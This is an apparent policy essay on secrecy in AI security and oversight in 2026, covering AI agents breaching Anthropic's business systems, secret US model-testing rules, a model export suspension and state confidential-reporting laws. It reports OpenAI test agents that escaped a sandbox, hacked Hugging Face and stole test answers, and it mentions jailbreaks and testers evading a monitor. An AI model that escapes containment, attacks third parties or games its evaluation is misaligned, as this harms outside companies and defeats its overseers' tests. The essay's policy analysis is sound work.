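Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic's business systems. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reported that the agents found paths into its sales, human-resources and IT systems. The Washington Post saw Cathedral's own account of the intrusion. Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which relayed the Post's story, reported that the agents got in through flaws in other companies' software and reached salary data, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages.

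Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of internal information, but said that model weights, source code and users' conversations with Claude were not compromised. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, it had blocked the access the same day, and it had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. It also thought Cathedral had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that some customers' contact and account details were exposed, and that the two companies disagreed about whether Cathedral had followed the rules for this kind of research.

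An alarming account of the intrusion could win customers for Cathedral and lose them for Anthropic. Outsiders cannot tell how close the agents came to the weights, which is the most important question. A company can protect its weights at level 3 and its salary records much less carefully, so the intrusion does not show that the weights were in danger. Staff records still matter to weight security, because RAND counts bribery and extortion among the ways to steal weights. A named auditor who already knew Anthropic's network could have said in one sentence whether the systems Cathedral reached were separate from those that hold the weights.

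On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room, and the company went to the FBI. Agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. The public found out four days later, when he appeared in court. Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, reported that the charge came from an unsealed criminal complaint and that, according to the Justice Department, the room was regularly used to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments. The complaint did not name OpenAI, but the company confirmed the story. In November, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

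OpenAI had a good reason to say nothing for those two weeks. It put a camera in the room, and according to the complaint, the camera recorded the engineer on 5 October looking at the place where the device had been. He would hardly have gone back if the company had already announced the discovery. The secrecy was also bound to end, because prosecutors eventually have to bring a criminal case before a court.

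ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes OpenAI as having "no indications" that the engineer improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about the weights, but the statement did not mention the conversations a recorder in a conference room could capture. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) warns that a brief conversation can be enough to give away some research ideas. OpenAI found that the recorder's contents were encrypted, so it may not have known what was on it. A regulator could have asked OpenAI to report confidentially who had used the room since 28 September, when OpenAI believed the recorder was installed, and what they had discussed.

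Both failures became public because somebody outside the company had a reason to reveal them. Cathedral wanted people to know what its agents could do, and prosecutors had to file a complaint. A foreign intelligence service that copied a model's weights would not reveal the theft, and the developer might prefer to stay silent too (see "Confidential reports on frontier AI capabilities" for when it must tell officials). Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer with no reported thefts may have excellent security, or it may have lost its weights without anybody outside finding out.

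## Secret evidence and secret rules in United States model testing

Most secrets about model weights belong to companies, but the US government also keeps three kinds of secrets when it tests frontier models before their release. It can hide the evidence about a model, such as a record of the model breaking into a practice network. It can hide the test, including the threshold above which a score counts as dangerous. It can also hide the rules on what the deciding body may do to a developer, which officials make the decision, and how the developer can object.

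In 2026 the federal government withheld much of the evidence, the test and the rules, citing national security for all three. A school, by comparison, keeps a pupil's answers private and the question paper secret until the day of the exam, but it makes public who marks the exam and how to appeal. The confidentiality of exam papers would not justify hiding the appeals procedure.

### Executive Order 14409

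President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process (a standard set of tests) for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting other officials, but the wording is unclear about whether the director judges each model or only sets the threshold.

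The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model under development was covered. A developer could then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It could also help the government choose those partners, who would get the model early to strengthen their defences. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed officials 90 days. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the former White House adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let developers take part "without delaying new model releases".

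The order provides that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House went further and denied that it was conducting any oversight of AI models, saying this would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". But the limit on licensing applies only to the frontier model section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to take two models off the market.

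The order classifies only the benchmarking process. It neither requires nor forbids publication of the voluntary framework.

### Is there a good reason for a secret test?

If a cyber benchmark were published, developers could train a model to score just below the threshold and avoid the review. A test of hacking ability may also contain working attacks, and a foreign intelligence service could infer from the choice of tasks which defences the NSA considers weak. These are good reasons to keep the tasks secret for as long as the NSA uses them.

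They are weaker reasons for hiding the threshold, at least in the way the order allows. Officials may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that the same would apply to the threshold. The developers most likely to learn it are therefore those with models close to it, who have the most to gain from gaming it. A hospital that wants to know how dangerous a model must be before the government steps in is not told, even though it has no way to game the threshold.

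The NSA could describe the threshold without revealing any of the test tasks. For example, it could say that a model is covered if it can take over a typical company's network without human help in more than half of its attempts. It could also publish tasks once it has replaced them, as exam boards do with past papers, so that outside experts could judge whether the test had measured anything useful.

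The order's test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall below the threshold. Outsiders can point out this gap because the order is public, though they could not find it by studying the benchmark.

### The testing centre stops publishing

The Commerce Department already had a unit that tested models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI was expanding its testing under new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI published some of its findings, including serious security weaknesses in freely downloadable models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

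On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the *Journal*'s account, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The officials were increasingly worried that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results within government.

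Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter dated 26 June, which his office released four days later as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He agreed with the administration about protecting critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that CAISI's reports helped other researchers build better tests and that its work on DeepSeek had let American businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked officials to allow publication "to the extent possible".

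Budd's example shows why the pause was too broad. An account of how an unreleased American model gets past a particular defence could help an attacker, so CAISI should not publish it while the defence is still in use. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models and look for weaknesses in private. Withholding findings about them would barely delay a criminal, and it would leave a company about to install one without a warning.

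The pause was also supposed to last only while agencies implemented the order, and the deadline for the benchmark and framework was 1 August. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (see "How the regulator itself is held to account").

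### The June suspension

On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of two models it had launched three days earlier, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and to stop foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for all users worldwide.

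The evidence behind the order was secret. Anthropic said that officials believed they had found a jailbreak for the safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from finding software flaws for attackers. The company had seen the jailbreak and thought it did not justify the restrictions, because it had revealed only "minor" flaws that other public models could also find. The suspension may have prevented serious attacks if Anthropic was wrong, but otherwise it protected almost nobody, since attackers could have used another model.

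Officials had good reason to hide the details of a jailbreak that still worked. But the two sides disagreed about a narrower question, whether other models could find the same flaws. An independent tester could have compared the models in private and published only a yes or no. Customers who had lost access would then have known whether to blame the company or the government.

The government's powers were equally unclear to outsiders. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, says in its memorandum that the Commerce Department had never before used its export-control authority to control access to an AI model. The executive order, which contained a clause against licensing, gave readers no reason to expect that it would. Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair,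 clear and grounded in technical facts", but that this action had not followed such a process.

On 26 June the department let a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. It did not name the partners or disclose the criteria for choosing them. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration, though this time there was no public order.

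Five senators wrote to the administration about these events on 3 August. In the letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they accepted that officials might have been responding to a real danger. They asked nine questions, nearly all about rules and powers, including which officials make these decisions, how a company can present its own technical evidence or appeal, and how the government tells an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. They also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they informally ask a developer to change a model and mention export controls as the alternative.

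The senators also worried about competition. They argued that if a model can disappear without notice, customers will plan around that risk, perhaps by choosing Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. One share price is weak evidence, but the general argument is sensible. A power company deciding whether to build an American model into its control room can adapt to strict rules more easily than to rules it can't read.

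### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework had been finished by the deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The official would not describe the contents, and said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials went through the framework with invited companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details.

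According to leaked details reported by Axios, the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source (the developer keeps the weights to itself), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a risk to national security. People briefed on the framework said it does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day government review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the company's employees would have limited access. Officials from various parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

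If these reports are accurate, even the companies involved could not be sure whether a model was covered. A company that disagreed with the outcome might not know which office to contact. Publishing the definitions would let lawyers and engineers outside the government object to vague ones before a dispute arose, though it would not by itself make them clearer.

The limit on employees' access would restrict internal deployment, which most rules about release do not cover. However, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers would then examine what the public will get, but they would miss whatever earlier versions had done inside the company. In July, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent that.

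The framework excludes models with downloadable weights, including the Chinese models that worry many officials. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials told companies this might change.

### Firms that were not briefed

Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing would not opt in to a review because they would not know what it involved. The secrecy could therefore reduce the number of models the government gets to test. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had warned in July that a voluntary system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

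Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that smaller companies also feared customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. Developers of open models were not sure whether they could submit a model. A large company that has commented on the draft and attended the briefing has an advantage over a rival that has done neither, and regulatory capture often starts with such advantages.

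Critics who seldom agree on AI policy objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, was disappointed that the White House had blocked publication. Twenty-eight organisations, among them the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president on 9 September to release the framework. In their letter, which ARI (2026) published, they conceded that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but they wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

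Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, similarly told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four federal bodies for the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it. It asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House set up under the executive order. It requested faster processing because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. None of the four had produced a document by 1 September, when the group sued and asked the court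 to order a quick response.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the "procedural and contractual architecture", including the criteria by which the government grants or withholds access to models. It does not seek the benchmark or the threshold, because the group was not asking for classified information. The group argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that excluded companies cannot find out why they were excluded.

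The complaint also makes a practical argument about safety. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on how its models had got into Hugging Face, and two independent research organisations published their own analysis the same day. Other developers could learn from these, but they could not tell whether the federal review tests for the same kind of failure. They might therefore duplicate its work, or leave something untested because each side assumed the other had covered it.

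In September the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The government answered on 30 October with a letter and an index. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page.

| Record | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
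|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a cyber information-sharing law; privileged communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, including discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the same cyber law; confidential commercial information |

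The government's case for withholding information is strongest for the 28 messages. It says that the trusted partners come from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. Such a list would be useful to a rival, or to a spy looking for the least secure organisation with early access to a powerful hacking tool. These are reasons to withhold the partners' names, but not the criteria for choosing them, which officials could publish without identifying anybody.

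The draft order is the only record the government cited about the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Presidents need candid legal advice, and American courts generally let them keep it confidential. But this means nobody outside the government can learn which law the framework rests on. Officials could solve this by naming the law in a public statement while keeping the advice secret.

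Its claim over the framework is the hardest to accept. The national-security exemption covers only documents that the government has properly classified, and in August an official had referred to the framework as unclassified. The exemption could still apply, because American rules have long allowed an agency to classify a document after someone has asked for it, if a senior official approves. Judges also tend to defer to the government about what would harm national security. But according to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage", which is odd given that officials had gone through the document with a group of companies less than a week after its date.

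The other two grounds look weaker. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government, but officials wrote the framework themselves. The privilege for internal deliberations mainly protects advice given before a decision, and in 1975 the Supreme Court held that it does not let agencies hide the rules they actually apply. The government can also invoke a broader privilege for presidential communications. However, in 2013 a federal judge refused to let it use that privilege to withhold an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had distributed the directive widely.

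By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds for withholding the seven pages. The judge can read them in private before deciding and can order the government to release part of them. The government says it cannot separate out any passage that could be released.

### Why hide the rules?

Officials say they are keeping the framework from the public because of national security and because the document is still evolving, according to the Daily Signal. The second reason is not persuasive. Developers regularly revise their own safety policies and publish each version with a date. People also have more need to look up a rule when it changes often.

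National security could justify withholding particular lines of the framework, such as any that state where the government stores the models it is testing or that give the threshold. Officials could black out those lines and release the rest. It is much harder to see how an enemy could use the name of the office that makes the decision, or the number of days a developer has to appeal.

A better argument, which officials have not made publicly, is that a voluntary framework is more like a contract than a law. Governments often negotiate contracts in confidence so that both sides can speak freely, and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse them. This would be convincing if refusal carried no risk, but every developer saw Anthropic lose its customers around the world within hours, under a power that the framework did not create and cannot remove. A contract also normally binds only those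 who sign it, while this framework determines which hospitals and banks get a new defensive tool early.

The government's record gives developers another reason to want the rules in writing. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reported that a federal judge ruled on 28 August that other actions against Anthropic were unlawful, including the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had applied the label after Anthropic refused to let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose". The ruling did not concern the June suspension. Anthropic knew about the label and could challenge it in court. If officials put a developer's model at the back of a secret queue over a similar dispute, the developer might never find out.

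The framework does badly on the factors that Manes proposed for judging secret rules. It affects a great many people, officials have released almost none of it, and they have set no date for releasing more. Officials could publish a short summary, as Britain's government did with its secret safeguards during Liberty's case against GCHQ. The summary could state the legal authority, the office that decides, the time limits, how to appeal and the criteria for choosing partners, without revealing any test questions or jailbreaks.

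## Confidential reports on frontier AI capabilities

Developers can choose whether to join the unpublished federal framework, but they must comply with state law. California has required large developers to report to the state in confidence since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will require the same from January 2027. The EU receives reports from developers that have signed its code of practice. These arrangements all followed a federal reporting requirement that lasted less than 15 months.

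### The 2023 federal order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. One part of the order required the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from any company that was training, or intended to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. This requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

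Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process and the model weights, and who held the weights. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, so officials could have compared the model a company described with the computers it had.

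In January 2024 the White House said the Commerce Department had started compelling companies to report. The department later proposed making the reports quarterly but had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Defense Production Act generally bars officials from publishing what companies tell them in confidence, so outsiders cannot tell what the reports contained or whether anyone acted on them.

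The order was unusual because it called for reports on models that did not exist yet. The state laws that followed call for reports on the risks of using a model or the harm it has done. None requires a developer to tell the state before starting a large training run.

### The rules in four places

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as Biden's order. They call a developer "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

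The three laws also define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

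The EU's code is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, and that the Commission could enforce the rules only from 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
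|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers; only large ones report on internal use | As in California | As in California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| Regular report | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | As in New York | A full report on each model, with updates |
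| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | The Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| What developers publish | Safety framework; a report on each released model | As in California | As in California, plus redacted audit reports; frameworks and audits start in 2028 | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
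| Yearly summary of incidents | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 | Not in the Code |
| What public-records requests cannot reach | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, certain whistleblower reports | Incident reports and probably internal-use summaries | As in California, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers | No blanket exemption, but officials can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or public security, among other things |

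In all three states, a developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting mistake. The text published by the New York State Senate exempts assessments of internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send them to the state is in section 1422. A judge would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended. Until one does, a journalist could reasonably request a summary and argue that no special exemption covers it, although New York's general trade-secret protection would still apply to parts of it.

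The states also differ in what officials may do with a confidential report. New York's office can pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and the copies remain exempt from public-records requests. California and Illinois expressly allow their officials to pass on incident reports, but do not mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find this omission confusing, because the summaries may contain the first news of a dangerous model, and a state emergency agency can do little about a threat to national security.

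The EU's model reports are much fuller. A signatory has to explain what its model can do, how it assessed and reduced the risks, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also include any reports from outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that the signatory must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the European market, and gets updates at least every six months for a company's most capable models. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats risk assessment as continuing throughout a model's life.

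A developer may never have to file a European report on a model it doesn't sell in Europe. If it keeps its best model for its own researchers, officials in California are more likely than those in Europe to receive information about it, though possibly only a single page.

### How California's internal-use reports became confidential

California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts what to do instead. Legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to carry out the group's recommendations. Until September, the bill would have required developers to publish assessments of the risks from models they used internally.

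The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists changes made to the bill after the committee first approved it. Developers would no longer have to publish their internal-use assessments and would instead send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which would keep them confidential. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and narrowed some categories of incident to events that cause actual harm.

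The committee's staff wrote that the changes addressed "opposition concerns". They warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments, dated 5 September. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The governor signed the bill on 29 September.

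Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, since a full assessment might describe how a model could evade its monitors. But the bill already let developers redact what they published to protect security or trade secrets. Legislators could have kept a redacted public version and sent the full assessment to the state. Under the final law, the public learns nothing about internal use beyond the general approach in a developer's framework, and the state receives only a summary.

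Oddly, this means that whether a risk assessment stays confidential can depend on whether the company releases the model. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, and their results, by the time it makes a new model available to others. If only staff use a model in March, its assessment can be confidential, but the company may have to publish a summary when it releases the model to customers in June. If the company instead decides that the model is too dangerous to release, the assessment stays confidential.

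The redaction rules cover only documents that a developer publishes, so they do not apply to the confidential summaries. Extending them to the summaries would have limited effect, because a company that writes its own summary can leave things out without redacting them. The law also does not specify what an assessment must cover. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty to report "any" assessment, without minimum standards, gives a company a reason to assess less. However, the law requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they assess the risks of internal use, and to follow those frameworks, so a company that promised quarterly tests could not simply stop doing them.

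From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The office must combine and anonymise the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office will have to write vaguely or risk letting readers guess which company an incident involved.

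The first report might not mention any incidents. Legislators would then not know whether developers had a safe year, failed to report incidents, or had only accidents that the law does not count. The office could help, without revealing anything about a model, by including how many internal-use summaries it received and how many companies sent them.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI had been testing how well agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity and put the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet.

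Without being told to, the agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

Many people would call this a critical safety incident, but it may not be one in law. The three states use the same definition, which has four parts:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury. Nobody has reported an injury from the breach.
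- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, but the damage was nowhere near $1 billion.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury. OpenAI arguably lost control, but again there was no injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

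Only the last part could apply, and all of its elements have to be present. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI by completing its test with stolen answers, but the agents may just have used every method they could find and hidden nothing. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not whether the agents would attack a real company, so the test probably does not excuse the incident. The greater catastrophic risk is the hardest element to establish. A model that hacks better is more dangerous, but that is true of most improvements in hacking ability, and this breach is a long way from a disaster with 50 deaths.

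A developer would often have to investigate an incident thoroughly before it knew whether the model had been deceptive. The state wants the report partly to find this out. As Arnold and Llerena put it, the law requires developers to already have the information that the report is supposed to produce.

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a slightly broader definition, under which a theft of model weights counts even if it only damages property. Legislators could use that wording for incident reports too, although it would not cover a model that escapes on its own.

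The EU's code fits the breach better. It requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days. Lawyers could still disagree about whether the requirement covers an internal test of an unreleased model.

Even if a state law did apply, it would not require much. A California incident report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list questions such a report could leave unanswered, such as how secure the sandbox was, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether there had been earlier warnings, and when OpenAI would restart the tests. The detailed account OpenAI published in August was voluntary. LaRoche (2026) adds in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws do not specify what investigation must follow an incident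 or what evidence a company must keep.

Arnold and Llerena would make developers report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, along with unexpected events that show advanced abilities or failed safeguards. This would produce more reports, which is why the Frontier Model Forum objects to broad definitions. Arnold and Llerena would therefore require only a brief notice while the company dealt with the problem, and a fuller report later or if officials asked for one. That seems a good compromise. A two-line notice in July would have taken OpenAI almost no effort, and officials could have decided whether to ask for more.

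### What a report on an internal model should contain

No state specifies which facts belong in a summary of internal-use risks, so two developers could send documents that officials cannot compare. Charnock and colleagues try to solve this with 15 questions in four categories.

The capabilities category covers what the model can do, how it relates to the company's public models, and how much of the company's computing power goes to internal models. Usage covers the tasks the model does and how long it works without supervision. Safety mitigations covers the company's safeguards and how it has tried to defeat them. Governance includes who may use the model, what they may not use it for, and what the company will do if the model behaves in worrying ways. Anthropic made this last kind of disclosure when it said it had set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before wide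 internal use.

Charnock and colleagues define an internal model by what it is used for, not by whether the public can use it. Their definition includes a public chatbot if engineers use it to write code for training its successor, but excludes a secret model used only to plan staff meals. This is sensible, because a model that helps to build other models could pass on a fault to all of them.

They would give priority to four of the 15 questions, which they think are useful to outsiders and fairly cheap for companies to answer. These ask:

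- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it plans to respond
- how the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards it has
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

Test scores are less dependable. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting results on benchmarks such as RE-Bench, which measures skill at AI research, but note that the best models may soon approach the maximum score. Once every model scores near the maximum, a regulator cannot see improvement from one quarter to the next, so the regulator should be able to change the tests it asks about.

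Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, so officials could learn of important changes earlier than on a fixed schedule. Suppose a company reports on 30 September and a week later lets its model edit training code without approval. Officials should hear about this in October under the proposal, rather than at the end of December. But the company decides whether a change is significant, and Charnock and colleagues concede that frequent reports could strain its staff and encourage rushed work.

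Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and colleagues have proposed a more precise trigger for updating reports. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, a company would update its report when something invalidates its safety case, the structured argument for why its use of the model is safe. Useful indicators include changes in the model's capabilities or in its opportunities to get around safety measures. A large jump in ability would call for a long report, while a quarter with little change might need only a page confirming the previous one. Charnock and colleagues would also count any new use of a model for sensitive work as a trigger, even if the company believes its safety case still holds. This is useful because a company with a bad safety case may be slower than others to notice the problem.

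### A sample report

A regulator could apply Kolt and colleagues' differential disclosure to each line of such a report. The table shows an invented developer's July to September report on an internal model. The vetted reviewer is an outside expert under a duty of confidentiality.

| Category | Field | Public | Vetted reviewer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models | A more capable version of our public model | Full training history | Short training history and planned release date |
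| Capabilities | Hacking | Can find serious software flaws without help | Transcripts, and access to the model | Took over a practice network in 7 of 10 attempts |
| Capabilities | Share of internal computing that goes to internal models | Withheld | 62 percent | 62 percent, up from 41 |
| Usage | Tasks | Writing code, producing training data, testing other models | Every system it can change | The most sensitive systems it can change |
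| Usage | Time it works alone | Usually hours, sometimes more than a day | Logs of the ten longest runs | Typically 3 hours, at most 26 |
| Usage | Training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews | Between half and three-quarters | A sample of unreviewed changes | 71 percent, down from 88 |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring | A second model checks its actions and alerts staff | Full design, at the company's offices | Summary of the design |
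| Safety mitigations | Stress tests | One weakness found, repair due by 30 November | The methods that worked | Testers evaded the monitor in 6 of 200 attempts; interim protection |
| Governance | Banned uses | Full list | Evidence that staff obey it | Full list and any violations |
| Governance | Access | Fewer than 500 staff | Access records | 430 staff, of whom 25 can alter the model |
| Governance | Incidents | One, with no harm outside the company | Logs | Date, cause and correction |

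The reviewer often sees more than the regulator. The reviewer has to look at the monitor's full design to judge whether it works, but does not have to be an official or take a copy away. The regulator mainly needs figures it can compare between companies and over time.

The most worrying change from the previous quarter in this example is that the share of training changes reviewed by a human expert fell from 88 to 71 percent. If the model's help doubled the number of changes from 1,000 a month to 2,000, the number nobody reviewed rose from 120 to 580, almost five times as many. An official who saw only the percentages would underestimate this increase, so the form should also require the total number of changes. It should also require a description of how experts review them, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, because an engineer who approves 300 changes in an afternoon has not really reviewed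 them.

The public version would help a rival very little, but readers can learn from it that an internal model helps build its successors and that nobody checks at least a quarter of the changes to the training pipeline. A legislator could ask the company about that.

Kolt and colleagues would also share some information with other developers, though the table has no column for them. Once the developer had repaired its monitor, a rival using a similar one should probably learn that testers had evaded the original.

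SB 53 requires almost none of this. The same developer could send California a paragraph saying it had assessed the catastrophic risk from internal use and considered it low.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

The hypothetical model's takeover of a practice network would not count as a critical safety incident, because it hurt nobody. California officials might learn of it from a quarterly summary, up to three months later, and the law does not expressly let the Office of Emergency Services forward that summary to federal cyber-defence officials. Several proposals would create a faster way to report such results.

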